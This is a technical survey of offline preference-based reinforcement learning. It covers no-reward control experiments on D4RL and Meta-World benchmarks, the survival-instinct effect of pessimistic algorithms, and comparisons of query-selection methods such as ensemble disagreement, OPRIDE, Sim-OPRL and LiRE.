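Most papers on offline preference learning judge a learned reward by the score of the policy trained with it. But a policy can also score well because the recorded behaviour was good. A control experiment can separate the two explanations by keeping the recordings and the training algorithm but replacing the reward with one that carries no information about the task, such as zero at every step. If the score barely falls, a high score on that benchmark is not evidence of a good reward. On several widely used benchmarks the score barely falls, and on some it rises.

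### Replacing the true reward with a constant

Shin and colleagues ran this control on 17 D4RL datasets. They trained policies with the true reward, with zero at every step, and with the dataset's average reward at every step. They averaged each result over three random seeds. Their main algorithm was advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to better returns than usual. They also scored a policy that acts at random.

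The table shows seven of the results. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner. Both earn reward for moving forward. Flow-merge is a traffic simulation. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-replay" recordings come from that policy's training up to that point.

| Dataset | Random policy | Zero reward | Average reward | True reward | Degradation |
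|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 | 87.3% |
| Maze2D-medium | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 134.6 | 86.3% |
| Flow-merge-random | 117.0 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 160.3 | 57.7% |
| HalfCheetah-random | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 | 11.0 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | −285.8 | 3830.2 | 3934.7 | 4138.2 | 4.6% |
| Hopper-medium | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1192.8 | 1152.1 | 0.0% |
| Hopper-random | 18.3 | 29.1 | 129.8 | 123.3 | 0.0% |

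On Hopper-medium, training with the average reward gave a slightly higher score than training with the true reward. On Maze2D-medium, using the average reward lowered the score from 134.6 to 30.5, which is worse than acting at random.

The last column measures how much of the achievable improvement depends on the reward. Let $T$ be the score with the true reward, and $A$, $Z$ and $U$ the scores with the average reward, with zero reward and with the random policy. The degradation is

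$$\frac{\max\big(T-\max(A,Z,U),\,0\big)}{T-\min(A,Z,U)}\times 100\%.$$

With the true reward, the score on Maze2D-medium is 89.8 points higher than with the best uninformed alternative and 104.1 points higher than with the worst, a ratio of 86.3 per cent. Shin and colleagues kept the datasets with a ratio of at least 20 per cent, a threshold they chose to leave a learned reward enough room to show an improvement. Five of the 17 datasets qualified: the two mazes, Flow-merge-random, HalfCheetah-random and Kitchen-complete, in which a robot arm operates kitchen objects.

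Some of these five are weaker tests than others. HalfCheetah-random barely qualifies, and even the true reward scores only 11 there, compared with about 4,100 on HalfCheetah-medium. The kitchen scores have only one decimal place, which is too few to check the 25 per cent printed for Kitchen-complete. For Kitchen-mixed, the printed degradation of 16.7 per cent does not match the scores beside it, since the average reward scored 0.5 and the true reward 0.3.

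Results for learned rewards should be read against this control. Shin and colleagues report those results on a scale where the random policy scores 0 and the policy trained on the true reward scores 100. On Hopper-medium, rewards learned from randomly chosen queries score 90. The average reward, which uses no labels, scores 104 on the same scale, so the 90 is not evidence that the labels helped. On Maze2D-medium, the learned rewards score 72 and the better of the two constant rewards scores −11, so the labels account for the whole 72.

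### Why copying can be enough

AWR gives each recorded action a weight that depends on its advantage, which is the return $R$ that followed the action minus the usual return $V(s)$ from that state:

$$w = \exp\!\left(\frac{R - V(s)}{\beta}\right).$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights favour successful actions. If all rewards are zero, $R$ and $V(s)$ are also zero, and every action has a weight of 1. The algorithm then imitates all recorded actions equally, which is behaviour cloning. Cloning competent hopping produces a policy that hops competently, but cloning a robot that travels between random points in a maze produces a policy with no tendency to stay at the task's one target.

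A nonzero constant reward can carry information when recordings differ in length. Suppose one recorded run continues for 10 steps after a given state and another for 20, with a reward of 1 per step. The mean return is 15, so the advantages are −5 and +5. With $\beta=5$ the weights are 0.37 and 2.72, and the longer run counts about seven times as much. With a reward of −1 per step, the shorter run counts about seven times as much instead. In Hopper a run ends when the robot falls, so the robot learns to stay upright from a positive constant. Training with the average reward scored higher than training with zero reward on all five Hopper datasets, and more than four times as high on Hopper-random. In HalfCheetah, where runs have a fixed length, the average reward did better than zero on only three of five datasets.

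This leak also affects learned rewards, because preference labels do not determine the reward's zero point. On Hopper, a reward model that happens to give most steps a positive value would reward staying upright even if it had learned nothing from the comparisons.

A small degradation can mean either that the recordings were good enough to copy or that the policy failed with both rewards. On HalfCheetah-expert, AWR scored 468 with the true reward and 511 with the average reward. BEAR, another offline algorithm, scored 11,329 and 11,269 on the same dataset. The BEAR scores support Shin and colleagues' explanation that expert recordings make reward information unnecessary, but the AWR scores mainly show that AWR did badly on this dataset.

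Whether a benchmark can test a learned reward depends on the algorithm as well as the data. On HalfCheetah-medium-replay, AWR's score fell by less than 5 per cent without reward information. The score of CQL, which lowers the estimated values of actions that the recordings do not support, fell from 5,603 with the true reward to 1,145 with the average reward and −512 with zero reward. On Maze2D-medium, BEAR scored 18.6 with the true reward, less than the random policy. Kitchen-complete reached the 20 per cent threshold with AWR but not with BEAR, CQL or a fourth algorithm, BCQ.

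### The survival instinct

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) found that policies trained on deliberately wrong rewards can outperform the recorded behaviour, which copying cannot explain. Li and colleagues trained an offline algorithm called ATAC on the Hopper recordings with zero rewards, with random rewards between 0 and 1, and with the true rewards multiplied by −1, which penalises the forward motion that the task rewards. The resulting policies often did much better than both the behaviour policy and a behaviour-cloning policy, and in some cases better than policies trained on the true reward. They also kept the robot upright for longer. The paper reports similar effects with five algorithms on dozens of datasets from D4RL and from Meta-World, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm.

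Li and colleagues attribute the result to both pessimism and the make-up of the data. A pessimistic algorithm assigns low values to situations the recordings don't cover, so the agent learns to stay in covered situations for as long as possible. They call this tendency the survival instinct. It produces good behaviour if the agent can't easily stay in covered situations while behaving badly.

They illustrate this with a grid in which touching a key earns a point and touching lava loses one. Recordings stopped as soon as the agent touched lava and otherwise continued to the end of the episode, and an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic algorithm learned the same key-reaching policy with zero, random or negated rewards, while behaviour cloning failed.

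This can happen with negated rewards. Suppose 10 steps remain, touching the lava now earns 1, touching the key earns −1 (once only), and all other recorded steps earn 0. The algorithm assigns the worst possible reward, −1, to every step that the recordings do not show. Going to the lava earns 1 and is followed by nine unrecorded steps, for a total of −8. Going to the key earns −1 and is followed by nine recorded steps at 0, for a total of −1. The agent therefore goes to the key, although touching the lava has the higher reward. With a milder penalty of 0.1 per unrecorded step, going to the lava would total 0.1 and the agent would choose it, so the effect requires enough pessimism about unrecorded steps.

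With a constant reward of −1, AWR would work against survival, because it gives more weight to runs that end early and adds no penalty for missing data. Its good scores with zero reward therefore come from copying the recorded behaviour, not from the survival instinct.

### When wrong rewards are harmless

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem. For a possibly wrong reward $\tilde r$, it finds

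$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi;\tilde r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d^{\pi}(s,a)=0\ \text{ wherever }\ d^{\mu}(s,a)=0,$$

where $d^{\pi}$ and $d^{\mu}$ describe how often the policy and the recordings visit each state-action pair. The policy maximises the wrong reward, but only among policies that stay within the recorded data throughout a run. Choosing a recorded action at each step does not guarantee this, because an action can appear in the recordings and still lead to a situation where they stop. The behaviour-cloning agent failed in the grid for this reason.

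The result also requires that the data cover what the best policy does and have what Li and colleagues call a positive bias. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest amount by which any solution to the constrained problem, for any of the wrong rewards under consideration, falls short of the best true return. The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the more positive the bias. If an optimal policy generated all the data, $\varepsilon$ is zero for every possible reward, because staying within the data means behaving optimally. Data can also have a positive bias if operators stop a robot before it does damage, or if recording stops when an attempt takes too long.

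The maze recordings lack this bias. They cover trips all over the maze, so a robot can go almost anywhere while staying within the data, and a negated reward would send it away from the target. This breadth also makes stitching possible. Li and colleagues point out that wider coverage allows a better policy if the reward is right, but makes the policy more sensitive to errors in the reward. Mistakes in preference learning are therefore likely to matter in an archive suited to teaching many new tasks.

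Li and colleagues also describe the effect as a form of safety. If the recordings contain only safe states, a pessimistic policy will rarely leave them, whatever the reward. But they warn that if this bias conflicts with what the user wants, offline learning may fail even with the right reward.

### Wrong rewards on weaker data

Li and colleagues generated all their Meta-World data from expert scripts with added noise. In *OPRIDE*, by Yang and colleagues, only 50 of the 1,000 trajectories for each task come purely from such scripts. The other 950 follow the noisy script but replace its choice with a random action 80 per cent of the time. If all trajectories are equally long, about 24 per cent of the actions still come from the script, so the data are weaker but retain a good deal of expert behaviour.

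Yang and colleagues trained policies on seven tasks with zero, random and negated rewards. The table compares these policies with ones trained on rewards learned from ten queries by three methods: Shin and colleagues' OPRL, Preference Transformer (which uses a transformer as its reward model), and Yang and colleagues' own method, OPRIDE.

| Task | Zero | Random | Negated | OPRL | Preference Transformer | OPRIDE |
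|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee-push | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 59.4 |
| disassemble | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 26.6 |
| hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 16.4 | 30.2 | 50.3 |
| push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 16.7 | 59.1 |
| push-wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 74.8 | 102.2 |
| soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 45.4 |
| sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 78.5 |

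Zero reward beat both OPRL and Preference Transformer on every task except soccer. On push it scored 57.5, against 10.6 for OPRL and 16.7 for Preference Transformer. It also beat three other preference methods on push, IPL, CPL and LiRE, which scored between 38 and 46. Taken at face value, these scores imply that a reward learned from a few labels can be worse than no reward. This is plausible, because a reward model fitted to ten comparisons can assign confident but wrong rewards to most of the archive, and the policy will then favour the wrong parts of the data.

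Negated rewards did much worse than a zero reward on coffee-push, push and push-wall, so on those tasks the data no longer keep a wrong reward from harming the policy. On soccer the negated reward scored 44.0, close to OPRIDE's 45.4, so a good score there is little evidence of a good reward. OPRIDE's advantage over the best uninformative or negated reward is clear on coffee-push, push-wall and sweep. On the other four tasks the reported spreads overlap.

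These comparisons assume that all the columns share the same data and scale, and the evidence supports this. Yang and colleagues describe one dataset design for Meta-World and one normalised score, and OPRIDE's results, including their spreads, are identical in the wrong-reward and ten-query comparisons. But the training algorithm may differ. The paper's main text says the wrong-reward runs used OPRIDE's offline algorithm, whereas the appendix lists the released code and original settings of the survival-instinct study.

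This discrepancy matters because of another result in the paper. OPRIDE trains its policies with IQL, which also imitates recorded actions weighted by their advantage, so it should reduce to behaviour cloning when all rewards are zero. Yet an entry labelled behaviour cloning scores 1.2 on push, while zero reward scores 57.5. Either the wrong-reward runs used a different algorithm or one of the numbers is unreliable. The same part of the paper gives OPRIDE 50.9 on push with ten queries, instead of 59.1. The push result is a good reason to run the control but weak evidence of how much harm a learned reward does, since part of the gap may come from the algorithm.

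### Datasets that can test a learned reward

Shin and colleagues found that reward information mattered most when the recordings were random or came from many different tasks. They therefore added open-ended tasks to the D4RL datasets they kept. In one, a robot had to reach a target in the medium maze while avoiding a region in the middle, and 25 actively chosen queries were enough to teach it the detour. In the open maze, besides the counter-clockwise orbit, they taught the robot to circle clockwise, trace a figure 2 or a Z, and stay near the top. They show the results for these maze tasks as plotted paths, without scores.

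In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the time the pole stayed balanced rose from 23 to 111 of 200 steps. Shin and colleagues counted the pole as upright when it was within 24 degrees of vertical. They also changed the simulator so that every run lasted 200 steps, even if the pole fell or the cart left the screen. Unlike in Hopper, run length therefore could not indicate which behaviour was good.

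They compared the trained policies with the random recordings rather than with a policy trained on zero reward. If they used AWR, as in their main experiments, zero reward would reproduce the recorded behaviour, so the two baselines should perform about the same. The experiment has another control, because the same recordings were used to teach opposite behaviours. Training on preferences for clockwise spinning raised it from 71 to 128 steps, and training on the opposite preferences brought counter-clockwise spinning to 190. A bias in the recordings alone could not produce both results. However, the two tasks are mirror images, so the difference between 128 and 190 suggests that results vary considerably between training runs.

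Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) avoided D4RL because of the survival instinct. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, they released new data with their method, LiRE, which learns from ranked lists of segments. The data cover Meta-World tasks and the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that learn to walk, hop and so on. The main "medium-replay" datasets contain experience that online learning agents gathered during training, so they mix poor and competent attempts. A smaller "medium-expert" collection comes from expert policies with added noise. Choi and colleagues tested methods with 500 or 1,000 labels and sometimes more, and noted that earlier datasets designed with the survival instinct in mind had been tested with 100 or fewer.

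Their results show that reward quality matters on several of these tasks. In box-close, where the arm puts a lid on a box, a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 93 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a policy trained on a standard reward model fitted to 500 labels from a scripted labeller. For pressing a button from above, the success rates were 88 and 10 per cent. Opening a drawer is a poor test because the policy trained on the standard model succeeded 98 per cent of the time, which left almost no room for improvement.

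We cannot infer from the low scores what zero reward would achieve, because in OPRIDE's push results, policies trained on poorly learned rewards scored far below the one trained on zero reward. The main results of Choi and colleagues include a row for the true reward but none for zero reward. Training on the true reward does not always give the best results either. In a version of the button task with a wall in the way, it led to 56 per cent success, while LiRE reached 79 per cent with 500 labels.

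### Checking for a no-reward baseline

Li and colleagues recommend that researchers train offline algorithms on wrong rewards as well as the true one, and use the scores to measure the bias of each dataset. When judging a preference-learning result, it is most useful to check whether the study reports a no-reward baseline, meaning a policy trained on the same recordings with the same algorithm and settings but zero reward. If runs can end early, the study should also try a positive and a negative constant, since either can carry information that zero does not. Comparing these baselines with the score from training on the true reward then shows how much room there was for improvement.

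If a study omits the baseline, a control from another paper can replace it only if that paper used the same dataset and algorithm, as the contrast between AWR and CQL on HalfCheetah-medium-replay shows. Comparing two preference methods with each other does not replace the baseline. One method may beat the other on Hopper only because its reward model gives most steps a positive value, and both may score lower than a constant reward.

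## Experiments on which segments to show people

People label only a tiny part of an archive, so a method has to choose which clips to show them. The main alternative to choosing pairs at random is to choose clips on which several reward models disagree. This makes reward models more accurate, but experiments conflict on whether it leads to better policies. Choosing clips based on disagreement about which policy is best has worked better, mostly in tests with scripted labellers.

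### Drawing pairs from a fixed archive

Dividing a million recorded steps into non-overlapping 50-step segments gives 20,000 segments and about 200 million possible pairs. If a segment can start at any step, there are about 500 billion pairs. Scoring them all is impractical, so Shin and colleagues score a random sample of pairs and show the labeller the best one found. The reward models can score many pairs in parallel, and the search can stop at any time.

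Showing random pairs without scoring them is simpler, but the labeller may never see rare behaviour. Suppose a robot drops its load in one segment out of 1,000. Ten random queries show 20 segments, so the chance that at least one contains a drop is 2 per cent. The chance rises to 18 per cent with 100 queries and 63 per cent with 500. If no labelled clip contains a drop, the reward model's estimate for drops is based only on other behaviour, even if avoiding them matters most to the user. Scoring 1,000 candidate pairs gives an 86 per cent chance that at least one contains a drop, but the labeller will see it only if the program also scores that pair as the most useful.

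Segment length affects these odds. If a one-step event happens once in 50,000 steps, it appears in one 50-step segment in 1,000 but only one 25-step segment in 2,000. Longer clips show more, but they take longer to watch, and each label reveals less about which step mattered. Yang and colleagues use 50-step segments for every task in their OPRIDE experiments, while Choi and colleagues analyse 25-step segments in one of the same families of robot-arm tasks, so the same number of labels can require different amounts of viewing.

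### Disagreement and information gain

To estimate how uncertain a reward model is, Shin and colleagues train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same labels from different random starting weights. If a fraction $p$ of the networks predicts that the first clip will be preferred, the disagreement score is $p(1-p)$. With ten networks, a five-to-five split scores 0.25, a nine-to-one split scores 0.09, and a unanimous prediction scores 0. The program selects the pair with the highest score for labelling.

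This score counts votes and ignores how confident each model is. Information gain, the other measure that Shin and colleagues tested, takes confidence into account:

$$\text{information gain} = H(\bar q) - \frac{H(q_1)+\dots+H(q_M)}{M}.$$

Here $q_1$ to $q_M$ are the probabilities that the $M$ models assign to the first clip winning, and $\bar q$ is their average. The entropy $H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$ measures the uncertainty of a prediction and equals 1 bit when $q = 1/2$. The first term is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. The difference is large when the models are individually confident but disagree.

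| Predicted chance that the first clip wins | Disagreement score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 from five models, 0.1 from five | 0.25 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.9 from nine models, 0.1 from one | 0.09 | 0.21 bits |
| 0.51 from five models, 0.49 from five | 0.25 | 0.0003 bits |

The disagreement score is as high as it can be when the models' predictions are split between 0.51 and 0.49, even though every prediction is close to 0.5 and the answer would add almost no information. Many pairs in a large pool will also tie for the highest score, because Shin and colleagues used seven models and the score can therefore take only four values.

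Both measures assume that the models' predictions differ wherever training data is lacking. But networks of the same design, trained on the same few labels, may make the same wrong prediction about unfamiliar behaviour, and neither measure would then detect the error. Shin and colleagues also tried replacing the ensemble with dropout, which takes less computation. It runs one network 30 times while randomly switching off parts of its last layer.

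### Random pairs against disagreement

Shin and colleagues compared these rules using a scripted labeller that always preferred the segment with the higher true return. They trained policies with AWR and averaged the results over three seeds. The table gives scores for the five datasets that passed their no-reward control, again scaled so that the true reward scores 100.

| Dataset | Random pairs | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble information gain |
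|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Maze2D-medium | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Flow-merge-random | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen-complete | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

Shin and colleagues write in their closing discussion that disagreement beat random choice on all five tasks, but in their own results random pairs scored 21 points higher on the traffic task, Flow-merge. Dropout did worse than the ensemble. With dropout, information gain did worse than random pairs on all five datasets, and disagreement did worse on four. Asking about the pairs that seem most uncertain can thus be worse than asking about random pairs if the uncertainty estimate is poor.

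The advantage of disagreement over random pairs on the mazes also depends on how the scores are averaged and which offline algorithm is used. Shin and colleagues recalculated the scores with the interquartile mean, which, for three runs, gives the middle one two-thirds of the weight. This shrank the gap from 14.8 points to 0.8 on Maze2D-medium and from 15.3 to 6.7 on Maze2D-umaze. Unusually poor runs with random pairs probably account for much of the original difference. When CQL replaced AWR as the offline algorithm, random pairs beat disagreement by 87.0 to 54.8 on Maze2D-umaze and by 41.1 to 33.1 on Maze2D-medium. Information gain did best of the three rules with CQL, scoring 100.4 and 115.4 respectively.

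The reward models improved much more consistently. After ten rounds of queries, models trained on pairs chosen by disagreement predicted preferences between held-out pairs better than models trained on random pairs, on all six tasks where Shin and colleagues measured this. In the traffic task they were right 88.1 per cent of the time, against 84.1 per cent with random pairs, yet the resulting policy was worse. This can happen because held-out accuracy counts every pair equally, whereas a policy's success depends mainly on the rewards for the behaviour it might choose. Better predictions about congested traffic, for example, may not help a policy choose between two good ways of keeping traffic moving.

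Choi and colleagues found almost no difference between choosing pairs by disagreement and choosing them at random on eight robot-arm tasks they designed to be sensitive to the reward. With 500 labels, success rates averaged 42.5 per cent for disagreement and 40.4 per cent for a standard reward model trained on random pairs. With 1,000 labels, the averages were 43.0 and 43.8 per cent. These experiments used six seeds and a third offline algorithm, IQL, so the uncertain benefit is not limited to Shin and colleagues' experiments, which used few runs.

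### Disagreement about values

OPRIDE is based on the idea that many errors in a reward model make no difference to the best policy. Yang and colleagues give an example with four actions. Two of them end the run and give an uncertain reward between −1 and 1. The other two give no immediate reward but lead to states with a high return. If comparisons are chosen by how uncertain the rewards are, people will be asked to compare the two actions that end the run, but their answer won't help choose a policy because the best policy takes neither action.

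OPRIDE therefore looks for disagreement between value functions. It fits several reward models to random resamples of the labels and uses IQL to train a value function for each. Because these values depend on what a good policy would do next, uncertainty about an action that such a policy would avoid has little effect on them. OPRIDE then searches the archive for the pair of clips $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and two value functions $V_i$ and $V_j$, with the largest

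$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|.$$

Suppose $V_i$ gives the clips values of 8 and 4, while $V_j$ gives them 3 and 7. The score is $|(8-3)-(4-7)| = 8$, because $V_i$ rates the first clip 4 higher than the second and $V_j$ rates it 4 lower. If $V_j$ gave values of 3 and −1, the score would be 0. The two functions would differ by 5 on each clip, but both would rate the first clip 4 higher than the second, and a comparison can't reveal a constant difference. After each answer, OPRIDE refits the reward models and value functions.

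Yang and colleagues analyse an idealised version of this procedure. They show that the expected shortfall from the best policy is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\dagger}\log(N|\mathcal{Q}||\Pi|)}{N(1-\gamma)^2}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa\, d\,\log(K|\Delta\mathcal{R}|)}{K(1-\gamma)}}.$$

The first term is the error from the archive's finite size $N$, and the second is the error from having only $K$ labelled queries. The symbols $|\mathcal{Q}|$, $|\Pi|$ and $|\Delta\mathcal{R}|$ denote the numbers of candidate value functions, policies and return differences. $C^{\dagger}$ measures coverage, and $\kappa$ again reflects how flat the logistic curve becomes. The Eluder dimension $d$ is roughly the length of the longest sequence of questions in which the earlier answers never settle the next one. Ignoring logarithms, quadrupling the labels halves the second term and leaves the first unchanged.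 With a large archive and ten labels, extra labels would therefore usually help more than extra recordings.

The bound applies to a procedure that runs two chosen policies to obtain each pair of trajectories, which an offline learner cannot do. For pairs taken from the archive, Yang and colleagues add a third term of order $\sqrt{C\log(N|\Delta\mathcal{R}|)/(N(1-\gamma))}$, where $C$ is the best policy's step-level ratio, computed for states alone. They omit the derivation of this term as standard, and extra labels do not reduce it. The idealised procedure also compares only policies that could still be the best, whereas the practical rule searches all recorded clips and may choose some that show behaviour unlike any good policy's. The analysis therefore supports the aim of the rule more than the program that Yang and colleagues tested.

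Each method received ten queries, and the results are averaged over five seeds. Across ten Meta-World tasks, Yang and colleagues report an average of 65.3 for OPRIDE, 57.0 for information-directed reward learning (IDRL), a method from 2021, and 30.4 for OPRL with disagreement queries. The individual OPRIDE scores average 67.3, so the printed figure seems to contain a small error. The appendix covers 24 tasks, on which the averages work out at 61.3, 52.5 and 32.9, in the same order. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot walks through mazes, they are 56.8, 52.8 and 27.1. OPRIDE did not score highest on every task; for pulling a lever, it scored 51.8 and OPRL scored 63.2. On some tasks, as the no-reward controls showed, a high score is weak evidence that the learned reward is good.

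Yang and colleagues contrast IDRL, which came second, with their own method, but *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) cites it as evidence for choosing questions that narrow down which policies could be best. On that reading, both of the leading methods choose questions that help identify the best policy, and the large gap is between these two methods and the ones that don't.

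The gap between OPRIDE and OPRL could also come from OPRIDE's discount rule, which gives future rewards less weight where its value estimates vary. An ablation kept this rule and varied only the choice of queries.

| Task | Random pairs | Reward disagreement | Value disagreement (OPRIDE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| bin-picking | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| button-press-wall | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| door-close | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
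| faucet-close | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| peg-insert-side | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| reach | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| sweep | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 56.8 | 83.5 |

Choosing pairs by reward disagreement beat choosing them at random on three of the seven tasks, but its average score was slightly lower. OPRIDE's rule did best on all seven, although it beat random pairs by only half a point on button-press-wall. Much of OPRIDE's improvement comes from peg-insert-side and sweep. Without those two tasks, the averages are 72.8 for random pairs, 73.9 for reward disagreement and 85.4 for OPRIDE. The appendix also compares differences in reward with differences in value, but this comparison repeats the scores in the last two columns, so it adds no independent evidence.

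These findings fit Shin and colleagues' data better than they fit their summary. The maze results that favoured disagreement came from three seeds, depended on a few runs and reversed under CQL. Yang and colleagues used more seeds but only ten labels, which may be too few to make an ensemble's disagreement informative. However, disagreement also gained little in Choi and colleagues' tests with 500 and 1,000 labels, which makes that explanation less likely. The three studies give good reason to expect disagreement queries to make the reward model more accurate, but little reason to expect them to improve the policy.

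The evidence for value disagreement shows larger effects but comes mainly from one paper. The benefits also depend on the number of queries. For hammering a nail, OPRIDE scored 50.3 with ten queries, 75.9 with 20 and 79.9 with 100. For taking apart an assembly, it scored 26.6 with ten queries and 38.3 with 100. Training took about an hour per task on one graphics card, and increasing the ensemble from two members to ten added 6 to 18 minutes. The total is modest, but refitting after each answer could keep a labeller waiting. Shin and colleagues ran into this problem in their pilot study while using a simpler method, so they had people label a pool of pairs in advance.

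### Asking about imagined behaviour

Every rule so far chooses only from clips in the archive. Pace and colleagues remove this limit with Sim-OPRL, which learns a model of the environment from the recordings and uses it to generate new behaviour for people to compare. People can then judge behaviour from a promising policy even if the archive contains no complete example of it.

Sim-OPRL first trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and treats the dynamics as uncertain where their predictions differ. It also keeps an ensemble of reward models. For each reward model, it trains a candidate policy in the learned dynamics model, with a penalty for entering uncertain regions. It then runs the candidates in the dynamics model and selects the two trajectories whose comparison is most uncertain. A person compares them, Sim-OPRL updates the reward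 models with the answer, and the cycle repeats. Finally, it trains a policy to maximise the average learned reward minus penalties for uncertainty about both the reward and the dynamics.

Sim-OPRL is therefore pessimistic about the dynamics and optimistic about the reward when it selects queries. Each candidate policy is the best one under some reward that the labels have not ruled out, so the labeller's answers can test those rewards. Optimism about the dynamics would not help in the same way, because the labeller's answers cannot correct the predicted dynamics. In Star MDP, a small hand-built problem, performance fell when Pace and colleagues removed the pessimism from the simulated trajectories or from the final policy.

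The theoretical advantage concerns coverage. For pairs taken from the archive, Pace and colleagues bound the error due to the learned reward by a quantity proportional to

$$\alpha\,\kappa\,C_R\,/\sqrt{N_p},$$

leaving out logarithms, where $N_p$ is the number of queries and $C_R$ measures how well the recorded trajectories cover the best policy for the purpose of learning the reward. The factor $\alpha$ is 1 for random pairs and at most 1 for uncertain pairs, so the theory allows active selection to help but does not guarantee it. For simulated pairs, both $\alpha$ and $C_R$ disappear. The error from learning the dynamics remains, with its own coverage coefficient.

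In the archive that Zhan and colleagues built from two rigid runs, for example, comparing the recorded runs could never show whether A or B was the better action at the last two steps. But each action appears at each step, so a learned model could generate one run ending in AA and another ending in BB. Comparing those two would quickly show which action people prefer.

Pace and colleagues counted how many queries each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. The table shows means over six experiments. The last column shows results for an online method, which has an advantage because it can act in the real environment.

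| Environment | Random recorded pairs | Uncertain recorded pairs | Sim-OPRL | Online method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| MiniGrid-FourRooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |

In a simulation of patients with sepsis, Sim-OPRL needed 225 queries, compared with 642 when querying uncertain recorded pairs and 75 for the online method. Its advantage over querying uncertain pairs is large in this simulation and in Star MDP, which suits Sim-OPRL, and smaller elsewhere. The HalfCheetah-random result deserves less weight because that dataset barely passed Shin and colleagues' control.

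In the table, uncertain pairs also clearly beat random ones in three environments, unlike in the Meta-World studies. The measure of uncertainty may explain the difference. Pace and colleagues use the largest difference between two models' predicted probabilities. A pair with predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8, while one with predictions of 0.51 and 0.49 scores only 0.02, even though a count of the models' votes would rate the second pair as highly uncertain. Other possible explanations are that their environments are mostly simpler and that their final policy avoids uncertain rewards. No experiment tests these explanations separately.

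Sim-OPRL relies on a good model of the environment. If errors in the dynamics model alone lower performance by $\epsilon_T$ points and the permitted shortfall is $\epsilon$, the number of queries grows in proportion to $1/(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2$. With a permitted shortfall of 20, raising $\epsilon_T$ from 5 to 15 multiplies the number of queries by nine. Experiments in Star MDP followed this pattern, with small archives requiring many more labels than large ones. Archives close to optimal behaviour generally required fewer labels, but a perfectly optimal archive made learning harder because it contained too little variety to compare.

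These experiments count how many answers the method needs but don't test whether people could give those answers reliably. A learned model predicts states, such as joint angles or blood pressure, which a program must turn into a picture or chart to show people. This is easy for a simulated robot but harder for a real one filmed by a camera. Small prediction errors can also accumulate over a trajectory until a robot's foot sinks into the floor or a patient recovers implausibly fast.

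A label on an unrealistic clip can still be useful if the person judges only the states and actions shown, because the answer is still evidence about their reward. But a doctor who sees a dangerous dose followed by a good recovery may reject the clip because of what the dose would really do. The reward model would then learn that the doctor dislikes the states shown, when the doctor was actually correcting the dynamics. The penalty for uncertain dynamics reduces this risk by keeping simulations near the recordings, though it cannot detect errors that all the models share. Pace and colleagues see an advantage for medicine, since experts could compare synthetic patients without access to real records.

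### Ranked lists

LiRE, the method of Choi and colleagues, gets more comparisons out of each answer by reusing the same segments. It builds a ranked list by binary insertion. To place a new segment among seven ranked from worst to best, the labeller first compares it with the fourth. If the new segment is better, the labeller then compares it with the sixth, and a third answer settles its position. These three answers imply how the new segment compares with all seven. If the labeller calls two segments equal, they share a rank.

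LiRE covers a smaller variety of segments because repeated questions about one segment leave fewer for others. In the experiments, each answer yielded about 11 training pairs but added only about 0.47 new segments on average. With 500 answers, LiRE therefore trained on some 5,700 pairs made from about 240 segments, whereas independent random pairs would have given 500 pairs made from 1,000 segments. To limit the loss of variety, LiRE starts a new list after every 100 answers by default.

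The ranked list also shows how strongly people prefer one segment to another. If people rank C above B and B above A, the reward model has to score C further above A than above B. Independent pairs rarely form such chains, because each segment usually appears in only one pair.

On the eight robot-arm tasks, LiRE's success rates average 74.8 per cent with 500 labels and 82.9 per cent with 1,000. The standard model trained on random pairs averages 40.4 and 43.8, and a policy trained on the true reward averages 86.1. For sweeping with 500 labels, however, LiRE reached 78 per cent, while disagreement queries reached 94.

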